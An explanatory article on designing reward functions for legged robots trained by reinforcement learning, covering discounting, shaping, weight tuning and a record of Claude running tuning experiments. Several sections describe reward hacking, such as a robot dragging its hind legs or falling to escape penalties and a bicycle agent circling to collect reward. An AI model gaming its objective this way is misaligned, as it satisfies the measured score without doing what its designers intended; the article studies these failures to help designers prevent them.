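# Designing rewards for robots and generating distinct behaviours to choose from

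## What a reward function is and why it is hard to write for a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula, called the reward function, that gives the machine a number at every step. Writing this formula is called reward design. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. For a walking robot, the algorithm works out where to put the feet, so the engineer doesn't have to specify it. But if the formula rewards something the engineer didn't intend, the robot learns to do that instead, sometimes very well.

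### A robot that should walk at one metre per second

One example task is making a four-legged robot walk forward at 1 metre per second. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Vaz (2026) trained a Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog, on a slightly broader task in which the commanded speed and direction vary. Their set-up has all the standard parts.

The state is the robot's full situation at one instant, including its speed, its tilt, the angles of its joints and the ground under its feet. The robot's computer receives only some of this, as 48 numbers. They cover the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the command, the position and speed of each of the twelve motorised joints, and the previous action. An action is twelve numbers, one target position per joint. The policy is the rule that turns the 48 numbers into an action. Here it is a small neural network that runs 50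 times a second. Dowdy and Vaz scale its output down to a fifth and add it to a standing pose, so an untrained network makes the robot wobble rather than swing its legs wildly.

After every action, the simulator computes a reward. One term in Dowdy and Vaz's formula is 5 × exp(−error), where the error is the gap between the commanded and the actual velocity. If the commanded velocity is 1 metre per second, this term gives a robot 5 per step for matching it. A robot moving at half that speed gets about 3.0, and one standing still gets about 1.8.

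The algorithm maximises the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Dowdy and Vaz use 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away is weighted at about 61% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away at about 8%.

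The speed term alone shows why the return matters more than the immediate reward. A robot that holds 1 metre per second indefinitely has a return of 500. One that lunges forward at that speed but falls after half a second, which ends the run, gets about 111. A robot that stands still gets about 184. So until the robot can stay upright for roughly a second at full speed, it scores higher by not moving, and an algorithm can easily settle on standing still.

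In training, the algorithm runs the current policy, notes which actions led to higher returns than expected, makes those actions more likely, and repeats. Because pushes, sensor noise and terrain differ from run to run, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over runs. Dowdy and Vaz repeated this loop 5,000 times with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics card, which took about three hours. They then copied the finished policy onto the real robot. The reward function was used only in training, but any mistakes in it still affected the policy that the robot ran.

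### Why the training happens in simulation

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe training entirely in simulation as a widely used approach to walking controllers. The reasons are mostly practical. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. They equate this to months of continuous operation on hardware, with wear, damaging falls and a person standing by to reset the machine. That is the training needed for a single reward function, and designing a reward can mean testing many. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, a method that searches for good rewards automatically, trained with each candidate reward for between 20 million and 98 million simulated steps. At 50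 steps a second, the upper figure is more than three weeks of continuous walking.

Simulators run thousands of robots in parallel and faster than real time. Training is now short enough that a 2025 paper on two-legged robots is titled *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. A simulator also gives the designer exact values for quantities that a real robot can only estimate, and Bao and colleagues list this full access to the state, which is useful for computing rewards, among its advantages. However, policies that work in simulation tend to fail on hardware because the simulated motors, friction or sensors differ from the real ones, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Robots can also learn without simulation. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) cite earlier work in which a robot learned to walk directly on hardware within minutes, using algorithms that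 reuse old experience instead of discarding it.

### The task metric and the training reward

A designer usually has a measure of success in mind, called the task metric, before writing a reward. For the walking robot, it might be whether the robot covers ten metres in ten seconds, give or take half a metre, without falling. The task metric evaluates a whole run, while the reward function scores each time step, and the two can have different formulas.

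The simplest option is to use success itself as the reward, giving 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward, and it rewards exactly what the designer wants. But an untrained robot falls over in every run, so every run scores zero and the algorithm has no way to rank one fall above another. A dense reward, such as the speed term above, gives points at every step for progress or good form, so a slightly better run scores slightly higher even if the robot still falls.

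Dense rewards can work much better than sparse ones in practice. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on twelve tabletop tasks. Policies trained with sparse rewards succeeded 17% of the time, while those trained with dense rewards written by people succeeded 74% of the time. But on four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid, policies trained with sparse rewards never succeeded, and even those trained with hand-written dense rewards succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

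Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook advises that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote this advice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and observe that designers seldom follow it, because a reward that states only the goal is often sparse. Designers add terms that guide learning, a practice called shaping, and most of the experts surveyed for the paper find those terms by trial and error.

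### Reward design as a search problem

If the reward can differ from the task metric, some choices of reward are better than others. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best choice using a fitness function, which scores the whole history of a learning agent, and a range of environments in which the agent should do well. The optimal reward function is the one for which an agent learning from it achieves the highest average fitness over those environments.

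Their experiment shows why this differs from using fitness as the reward. A simulated creature lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the creature cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based only on hunger also penalised thirst, and the best penalty was just 0.04, where rewards could range from −1 to 1. Rewards that made quenched thirst too attractive produced a creature that was seldom thirsty but ate too little. So a designer's own measure may be a poor training reward even when it is exact and available, and the useful additions work only within a narrow range.

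Lee and colleagues restate the problem for a designer who begins with an instruction, such as a sentence describing the behaviour. They look for the reward R* that satisfies

R* ∈ argmax over R of S( L(E, R), I )

E is the environment, meaning the robot and its simulated world. L is the learning algorithm, which takes the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. I is the instruction, and S scores how well the policy's behaviour matches it. The aim is to choose the reward function so that training produces the policy the designer judges best. Singh and colleagues needed a fitness function that a computer could evaluate, but in the newer version S can be a verdict on a video.

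L is the awkward part of the formula because the designer judges behaviour but can only edit R, and a whole training run lies between the two. To make the robot lift its feet higher, the designer has to change a term or a weight, train again and look at the result. The new policy may lift its feet but also walk more slowly, or the change may have no effect because some other term outweighs it. The same reward can also produce different behaviour under a different algorithm, or under the same algorithm with a different random start.

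### Where the difficulty comes from

A reward is one number, but the designer nearly always wants several things. The walking robot should keep its speed, stay level, limit the strain on its motors and put its feet down softly. Dowdy and Vaz's reward has nineteen terms, with weights from 0.00002 to 100 that determine how much of one goal to give up for another. A robot that walks at 0.8 metres per second instead of 1 loses about 0.9 per step from the speed term. If the slower walk reduces the penalties for effort and jerky motion by more than 0.9, the best-scoring policy walks at 0.8, even though the designer intended 1.

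Sometimes no weights exist that would combine a task's objectives into a suitable reward. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single number computed from the current situation alone cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Weighted sums are still useful, and nearly everyone uses them, but a designer who can't find the right weights may not be at fault.

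Some aims are very hard to write down as a reward function. Almost anyone can tell a trot from a limp, but few people could write a formula for the difference. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that is instructed to trot forward but may instead pull itself along on its front legs and drag the hind ones, earning a high reward for forward motion without trotting. They call this mismatch the behavioural gap and define it as the average discrepancy between the policy's runs and what the user had in mind. They concede that nobody can compute it, because the discrepancy is a criterion in a person's head.

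Task metrics can also miss how a robot completes a task. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid had to push a package to a target while keeping contact with it, and the system interpreted the instruction as requiring both hands. Early in the search for a reward, the policy already succeeded every time, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would have stopped there. But the policy scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction, because the robot was leaning its torso on the package. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes video together with text, gave that score, so it is an estimate of what a person would say.

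A reward also has to work in situations its designer did not imagine. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers imagine a typical range of behaviour and write a reward that tracks their goal within it. Their example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But training moves behaviour towards whatever scores highest, which can be well outside the range where anyone checked the reward. In their experiments, the link between average speed and short journeys broke down during training. Unexpected terrain can cause a similar problem for legged robots. Frey and colleagues note that a reward for tracking a set velocity can prevent a robot from learning to jump over gaps. This reward is reasonable on flat ground, but it penalises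 the change of speed needed to cross a gap.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

A reward is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best is not the behaviour the designer intended. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a reward scores highly by doing something the designer did not want. A robot that hacks its reward has a high return but a poor task metric, whereas a robot that fails to learn has a low return too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for logging return and the task metric separately. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

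Researchers disagree about how strict the formal definition of a misspecified reward should be. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks behaviours differently from the true objective. This includes a reward that misranks two bad gaits, an error that may not matter to a designer who deploys only the best policy.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy, the reward used in training, with the true reward. They call the two hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), but lower on the true reward (1 against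 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so leaving something out is sometimes harmless, though rarely in general. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that score every policy the same.

By that standard, practically every reward function for a robot is hackable, so the definition is little help to somebody who has to write one. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more practical definition. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some baseline policy, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the baseline. For a walking robot, the baseline could be the controller that came with the machine.

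Some unwanted behaviour calls for a change to the environment rather than a new reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The designer should change the reward if the robot shuffles because shuffling earns a high reward, but repair the simulator if the robot gains speed from a fault in the simulated friction.

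Much of the research on this problem aims to improve the reward. Designers revise it after watching the behaviour it produced, use algorithms to estimate what they meant from what they wrote, and now also have language models draft and rewrite it. Other researchers accept that the reward will stay incomplete. They train several policies that all do the task in visibly different ways, and the designer watches them and picks one. This helps because people recognise a good gait far more easily than they can define it. However, the designer can pick a good gait only if one of the policies produces it, and can reject a policy only for faults that are visible when the robot moves.

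## Writing a first reward for a walking robot

Rewards for legged robots tend to contain the same dozen or so terms, so a designer writing a first one can copy the formulas and focus on choosing the weights. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) publish a complete list in *CARO*, a method for helping walking robots cope with unexpected loads. They used this reward to train a small four-legged robot, the DeepRobotics Lite3, in about four hours on a laptop, and the policy then walked on the real robot without further training.

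| Term | What the formula computes at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−(velocity error)² / σ) | 1.0 |
| Turning | exp(−(turning-rate error)² / σ) | 0.5 |
| Bouncing | (vertical speed)² | −2.0 |
| Rocking | (roll and pitch rates)² | −0.05 |
| Tilt | (horizontal part of gravity, seen from the body)² | −0.2 |
| Body height | (height − 0.36 m)² | −1.0 |
| Torque | sum of squared motor torques | −0.00001 |
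| Joint acceleration | sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Jerky actions | (this action − previous action)² | −0.01 |
| Collisions | number of body parts hitting something | −1.0 |
| Joint limits | distance past the limit | −10 |
| Foot air time | time in the air − 0.5 s, when a foot lands | 1.0 |
| Standstill | distance of the joints from the default pose | −0.05 |
| Foot slip | speed of the feet that touch the ground | −0.05 |

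The reward for a step is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by its weight.

### What the terms do

Only the first two terms describe the task. The number σ in them sets how quickly the reward drops as the robot misses its target speed. Sabatini and colleagues use a divisor of 0.25 for seven robots from two manufacturers. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.9 earns 0.96 of the full reward, one moving at half speed earns 0.37, and one standing still earns 0.018. *Around the World* (2026) uses a divisor of 0.005 for a 270-gram quadruped. A robot at 0.9 metres per second would then earn only 0.14, and one at half speed practically nothing. A narrow curve noticeably lowers the reward for errors of a few centimetres per second, but it gives a robot that can't yet walk almost no extra reward for moving slightly faster.

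Most of the other terms penalize squared quantities, so one violent motion is penalized more than several gentle ones. Changing a joint target by 0.4 radians in one step incurs the same penalty as sixteen changes of 0.1 radians. The tilt term uses the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body. Gravity points straight down through the body when it is level and gains a horizontal component, measured in the body's frame, as it leans.

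The weights differ by a factor of 40 million, largely because the quantities have different units. Suppose each of the robot's twelve motors produces 10 newton-metres of torque and accelerates its joint at 100 radians per second squared. The squared torques add up to 1,200, giving a penalty of 0.012, and the squared accelerations add up to 120,000, giving a penalty of 0.03. Bouncing at 0.2 metres per second subtracts another 0.08, and leaning by ten degrees subtracts 0.006. The penalties total about 0.13 per step, while the two tracking terms can contribute up to 1.5, so the reward favours walking.

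Eight of Yang and colleagues' weights are identical to the ones Sabatini and colleagues list for ANYmal, a much heavier quadruped, which suggests that both sets came from a common template. But weights can't always be copied from one robot to another. Sabatini and colleagues weight torque twenty times as heavily for the lighter Unitree quadrupeds as for ANYmal, probably because a light robot needs less torque and squaring it makes the difference larger.

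The air-time term discourages shuffling. Yang and colleagues compute it when a foot lands, and subtract reward if the foot was in the air for less than half a second. Published versions score the same step differently. A step with 0.4 seconds in the air scores -0.1 under Yang and colleagues' formula and 0 in *Around the World*, which doesn't penalise short steps. It scores 0.5 in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), where the threshold is 0.3 seconds and the weight is 5.

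Yang and colleagues' list has no term for symmetry, so a robot could limp and still score well. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty on differences in air time between the feet, with a weight of −1. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, instead give a two-legged robot more reward when its left and right hips are at similar angles. Taken literally, this reward is highest when the legs are side by side, which no robot can maintain while running. Comparing air times avoids this problem because the feet can spend equal time in the air over a whole stride while doing opposite things at any one moment.

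### The rule for ending a run

The designer also has to define a fall, because a fall ends the run and stops all further reward. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, the run continues as long as the robot's base, hips and thighs touch nothing. Jeon and colleagues end a run if the body leans more than about 44 degrees, moves faster than 10 metres per second or spins faster than 5 radians per second, or if the robot collides with itself. Any of these subtracts 100 from the reward. Sabatini and colleagues give falls a weight of −200 on their two humanoids, but list no such term for their quadrupeds.

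Simulators also stop runs at a time limit, and the learning algorithm has to treat this differently from a fall. A fallen robot will earn no more reward, but one still walking at the time limit would have kept earning it, so the algorithm should add an estimate of that future reward. If it treats the time limit as a fall, it undervalues good states near the end of a run. Sabatini and colleagues found that confusing the two was one of the faults that kept Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, from learning well in large simulations.

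### When falling over scores best

A reward can contain sensible terms and still favour a robot that throws itself on the ground. Take a robot that should walk at 1 metre per second, with a tracking term of exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) and penalties that are too heavy. There are three behaviours to compare:

- **Walking** at 0.9 metres per second earns 0.961 per step and pays 1.0 in penalties.
- **Standing** earns 0.018 per step and pays 0.02.
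- **Falling** costs 0.1 per step and ends the run after ten steps.

The first row of the table gives the undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps. Each other row changes one thing in that set-up. In these rows, the whole loss from falling counts as penalty.

| Set-up | Walking | Standing | Falling | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −39 | −1.7 | −1 | Falling |
| Bonus of 0.2 per step for staying up | 161 | 198 | 1 | Standing |
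| Charge of 200 for a fall | −39 | −1.7 | −201 | Standing |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | −3.9 | −0.17 | −0.96 | Standing |
| All penalties halved | 461 | 8.3 | −0.5 | Walking |

Falling scores highest under the original reward because every behaviour loses points and a fall stops the losses early. The obvious fixes are to reward the robot for staying up, as *Around the World* does with a bonus of 0.2 per step, or to penalise it for falling. Both make falling unattractive, but standing still then scores highest. Walking and standing robots both stay up for the whole run, so neither change affects the gap of about 37 points between them.

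That gap depends on the balance between tracking and penalties. Cutting every penalty by 4% makes walking the highest-scoring behaviour, but by less than two points over 1,000 steps, which random variation in training could easily hide. Halving the penalties gives walking a lead of more than 450 points. Doubling the tracking weight instead would work equally well, because multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant never changes which behaviour is best.

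The discount factor also affects which bad behaviour the formula favours, though a designer might never think of this setting of the learning algorithm as part of the reward. At 0.99, the small penalty for standing counts for less and less as the run goes on, while the penalty for falling applies at once.

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) report similar failures in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a record of fourteen rounds of tuning for a simulated quadruped. Harsh penalties produced policies whose runs all ended with the body hitting the ground. Another type of policy survived its runs by standing still. The record doesn't establish that any robot learned to fall on purpose, because a robot that never learned to walk would produce the same statistics. The distinction may matter little to the designer, since an untrained robot falls anyway and a reward like the one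 above gives it no reason to stop falling.

### Paying for progress

Designers often try to speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

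Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a line of four positions followed by a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. A rider who goes straight to the goal from the far end collects 100 − 3 = 97. If each move forward along the line also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and back gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 instead of −2. Without discounting, the rider can then collect more reward by going back and forth for long enough than by any direct trip.

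Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as how close it is to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally pays, and moving back costs.

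To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a run of T steps that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later state in the middle of the run. Mathematicians call this telescoping, and only the two ends survive:

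total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the first part shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. If the task does end, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state, which removes that part as well. The shaped return is then

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still give a bonus of 3 for each move forward, but a move back now subtracts an extra 3. The total reward for moving forward and back is again −2, as it was without any bonus.

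The condition that Φ be zero in final states is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ is the number of metres a robot has walked, with no discounting. A robot that walks six metres collects 6 in extra reward, and if it then falls, the last step must subtract all 6. If the designer forgets to set Φ to zero after a fall, the robot keeps the 6, and walking before falling becomes more attractive than it was under the original reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this condition came from later work, not the 1999 theorem.

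Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy score highest. The exception is rescaling the whole reward, which is harmless.

### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward, including any mistakes in that ranking. In the falling example, a potential would shift −39, −1.7 and −1 by the same amount, so falling would remain the best option. The designer would still have to rebalance the tracking term and the penalties.

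For the same reason, a potential can't encode a lasting preference about style. A designer adds a torque penalty so that a gentle gait scores higher than a rough one that tracks the speed equally well, so the penalty has to change the ranking. Most terms in a locomotion reward serve this purpose, and if they were all rewritten as potentials, the reward would no longer favour one style of movement over another.

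The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning either. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed depends on how the designer defines the potential, and Bahrpeyma describes the theory on this point as limited. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several simple learning algorithms, adding a potential affects learning in the same way as using Φ as the initial guess of how much reward each state leads to. A good guess saves time, but the algorithm has to correct a bad one through experience. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks, which walking robots use.

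The ideal potential would be the exact return that the best policy can get from each state, but a designer who already knew that would have little need for training. A rough estimate is possible in simple cases. Klassen describes a grid world where moves go in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, so the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 approximates the number of steps left. Nobody has such a simple estimate for a robot with two legs and ten motors.

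Jeon and colleagues tested the idea by training a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run. They added three shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and leg symmetry, either directly or as potentials. The potentials made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to their weights and so easier to tune. This is useful in a first reward, where the weights are mostly guesses.

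But Jeon and colleagues had to give up the guarantee to get this result. Training was unstable with the proper discount factor in the potential, so they replaced it with 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. Part of the difficulty is that a robot holding a good posture, with a constant positive potential Φ, receives γΦ − Φ, which is a small penalty on every step when γ is 0.99. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the robot does, as the theorem requires, but the learning algorithm learns from noisy estimates based on short stretches of the run.

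### Hard limits and recorded motion

Designers have several ways to set fewer weights by hand. They can train a policy that takes the weights as an input and choose the values after training. They can also replace some penalties with hard limits, or replace descriptions of good style with a recording of motion in that style.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, use limits on a six-legged robot. Their policy proposes a position for each joint, and a second controller calculates the motor torques from a ranked list of conditions, never breaking a higher one to satisfy a lower one. The laws of motion come first, followed by the joint limits, the torque limits and then the policy's proposal. Preventing foot slip, keeping the forces on the ground acceptable and steadying the body rank below these. The policy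 therefore can't exceed a torque limit however much reward it would gain, whereas with a penalty it would exceed the limit whenever the gain was larger than the penalty.

Moving a requirement out of the reward also helps with the falling problem, since a walking robot no longer loses points for torque that its motors can safely deliver. Wang and colleagues can add the rules about foot slip and ground forces when they put the trained policy on the real robot, and adjust them there without retraining.

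However, a limit on torque does not discourage high torque below that limit, so a robot could run its motors just under the maximum and still satisfy every condition. Wang and colleagues still penalise energy use, and their reward has seven weighted terms, only two fewer than Sabatini and colleagues use for ANYmal. They also had to supply the limits, the order of the conditions and a model of the robot's dynamics. Their list ranks preventing foot slip below following the policy's proposal, so the controller will let a foot slide if following the policy requires it. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable on an icy slope, for example.

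Recorded motion helps with qualities that are hard to put into a formula. Sabatini and colleagues report that high rewards on one of their humanoids, the Unitree G1, did not always mean natural movement, even though the reward included terms for posture, foot sliding and unusual joint angles. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, describes rewarding a robot for copying recorded human walks. The designers wanted the robot to land on its heels, push off with its toes and swing its arms in time with its legs, and rewarding it for copying the recordings covered all of this without a separate formula for each. Figure still needed other terms for tracking speed, saving power and coping with pushes and rough ground.

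A reward for copying recorded movements also has weights to set. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), on robots that mimic movements in real time, lists six imitation terms for a quadruped, covering the feet, joints, speed, rotation, tilt and height. Each term has a weight and a second number that sets how close the copy must be, and these values differ between robots. Even with a recording to follow, the humanoids needed additional terms for air time, foot sliding, the distance between the feet and keeping the soles level.

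The designer must also choose the recording and adapt it to the robot's different proportions and joints. Jeon and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to match its reference at the expense of the task. A recording of a person strolling on a flat floor does not show how to recover from a shove, and a robot whose reward puts too much weight on imitation may keep strolling when it should step quickly sideways.

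## Revising the reward after each training run

The weights in a first reward are mostly guesses, so the designer trains a policy, looks at what it does, changes the reward and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of programs that automate this loop, mentions that the loop is jokingly called "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

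### What one weight can do

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows the effect of a single weight in a small video-game task. An agent has to get round two walls to reach a goal, and because its reward favours arriving quickly, it learns the shortest path and scrapes along the walls. The researchers wanted a more central path, like a human player's, so they added a penalty for being close to a wall. When they weighted the penalty too heavily, the agent swung out much too far. In another badly balanced version, it went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. A balanced weight produced the central path.

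An invented example shows why the balance is hard to find. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per second and gains A points for each metre of average distance from the walls.

| Path | Time | Average distance | A = 1 | A = 5 | A = 20 | A = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 10 s | 0 m | **−10** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Central | 12 s | 1 m | −11 | **−7** | 8 | 18 |
| Wide detour | 20 s | 1.5 m | −18.5 | −12.5 | **10** | 25 |
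| Waiting in a far corner | 60 s | 3 m | −57 | −45 | 0 | **30** |

The central path scores highest for any A between 2 and 16. A designer who doubles A from 5 to 10 sees no change and may conclude that the term does nothing. Doubling A again to 20 produces the wide detour, and doubling it to 40 produces the corner. A real agent can choose among many more paths, so its behaviour should shift more gradually, but Microsoft Research describes the same pattern, in which too low a weight on style has no visible effect and too high a weight ruins the navigation.

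Each training run can take hours, and the researchers call tuning the ratio of task and style weights by hand "laborious and mind-numbingly boring". They let the designer set a minimum task performance instead. If the agent loses a point per second, a minimum of −15 means it must arrive within 15 seconds, a limit that is easier for a designer to interpret than a ratio of weights. The program raises the weight on style while the agent is faster than that and lowers it when the agent is slower. In their test, the agent started with a task reward of 150. With a minimum of 150, it stayed near the walls because it had no time to spare, and it moved further from them as the researchers lowered the minimum to 110.

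They also report better results after turning the style reward into a potential. This is a little puzzling, because a true potential can't change which path scores highest, so a perfectly trained agent should return to the walls. The style probably lasted because training stopped before the agent reached that point, or because the implementation didn't follow the formula exactly.

### One turn of the loop

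The designer first has to decide how long to let a run continue. If every robot still falls, the run may never succeed or may just need more training, and the best way to tell is to compare it with an earlier successful run at the same point in training. In one comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, stopping runs early based on their own reward cut the simulated steps per search from 24.8 million to 10.7 million. The policies were no worse, although three repetitions are too few to rule out a small drop in performance.

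The last policy of a run is not always the best one. The benchmark tested 30 design choices and only four clearly helped, one of which was to keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the highest return during training. This rule can pick a worse policy if the penalties grow during the run, since early checkpoints then score well partly because their penalties were small.

Next, the designer watches rollouts, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that sets up and tunes robot training, and compares it with two other automated systems on putting an object into a drawer. HARBOR and one of the others detected that the arm lifted the object too little and hit the drawer, and they reached 94% and 36% success respectively. The third system did not diagnose these faults and never succeeded. HARBOR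 also had tips written by people, so its lead is only partly due to watching the robot.

Some quantities are hard to judge by eye. Two of the benchmark's authors rated how fully policies completed their tasks. The rank correlation between their ratings and the measured scores, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.78 for tabletop tasks but 0.57 for a set of simpler simulated robots, whose speed is difficult to see. A designer should therefore have the measured speed next to the video.

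The curve of each reward term helps explain what the video shows. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking each term separately, along with success and constraint violations. If the penalties shrink while the speed term stays flat, the robot is learning to save effort without learning to walk. A penalty near zero is harder to interpret. The term may be irrelevant, or the policy may have learned to avoid the behaviour it penalises, in which case deleting the term could bring that behaviour back.

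The designer then forms a hypothesis that the next run could refute. For example, a robot may shuffle because lifting its feet adds more joint-acceleration penalty than air-time reward. If so, halving the acceleration penalty should lengthen the steps. Writing down the prediction and the result helps, since few people can remember dozens of runs. When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the history of earlier experiments from their automated search, average accuracy on three gaits fell from 51% to 11%. Their search uses language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

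Changing one weight at a time makes it clear what caused the result, but it takes a whole run for each weight and can miss changes that only work together. A reasonable compromise is to start several runs at once, each with one change to the same baseline, and then train again with the successful changes combined. Running everything in a single batch can give worse results, though. The benchmark gave an automated designer 16 runs, either all at once or in successive rounds. The arrangement made little difference on seven of ten tabletop tasks, but on three harder ones the single batch did worst because the designer had no earlier results to learn from.

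The new run can start from scratch or continue from a checkpoint. Sadikoglu and colleagues start every policy from scratch so that earlier training doesn't affect the comparison between rewards. Microsoft Research continued from a checkpoint, which takes less compute when the robot already does the task and needs only a different style. *PhySA* (2026) edits single reward terms between phases of one continuing run, for instance raising the penalty on effort at a humanoid's two knees.

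Continuing training from an earlier policy also has risks. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that abrupt reward changes disturb the algorithm's estimates of future reward and can leave a policy suited to an intermediate objective. The final behaviour also depends on every reward used in training, so the last reward formula alone may not reproduce it. In the benchmark, starting from the best earlier policy showed no clear benefit. Continuing is reasonable for quickly testing an idea, but the designer should confirm a promising reward by training from scratch.

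### Seventy experiments on one quadruped

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) observes that papers on legged robots often leave out the trial and error behind their rewards. The March 2026 record by Khandelwal and Gupta describes this process unusually fully. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen waves on a simulated quadruped with twelve joints. A person set the broad directions, and Claude read the code, edited the rewards and terrain, started and stopped runs, and proposed the next wave. Claude mostly tuned existing reward terms, unlike systems that write reward code from a task description.

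The first runs on rough ground had a mean reward of about 7. Softer penalties, such as a tilt weight of −1 instead of −5, helped the robot explore, and one run reached 21 before it froze after about 154 training iterations. A deadlock in the physics engine caused the freeze, and Claude traced the deadlock to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes. Before Claude found this, a poor result could have come from either a bad reward or a simulator that had stopped working. With softer penalties on different terrain, a run completed 500 iterations, and its terrain level, a measure of the ground's difficulty, reached 6.59 instead of 0.53. The new terrain and the longer run probably explain most of that gain.

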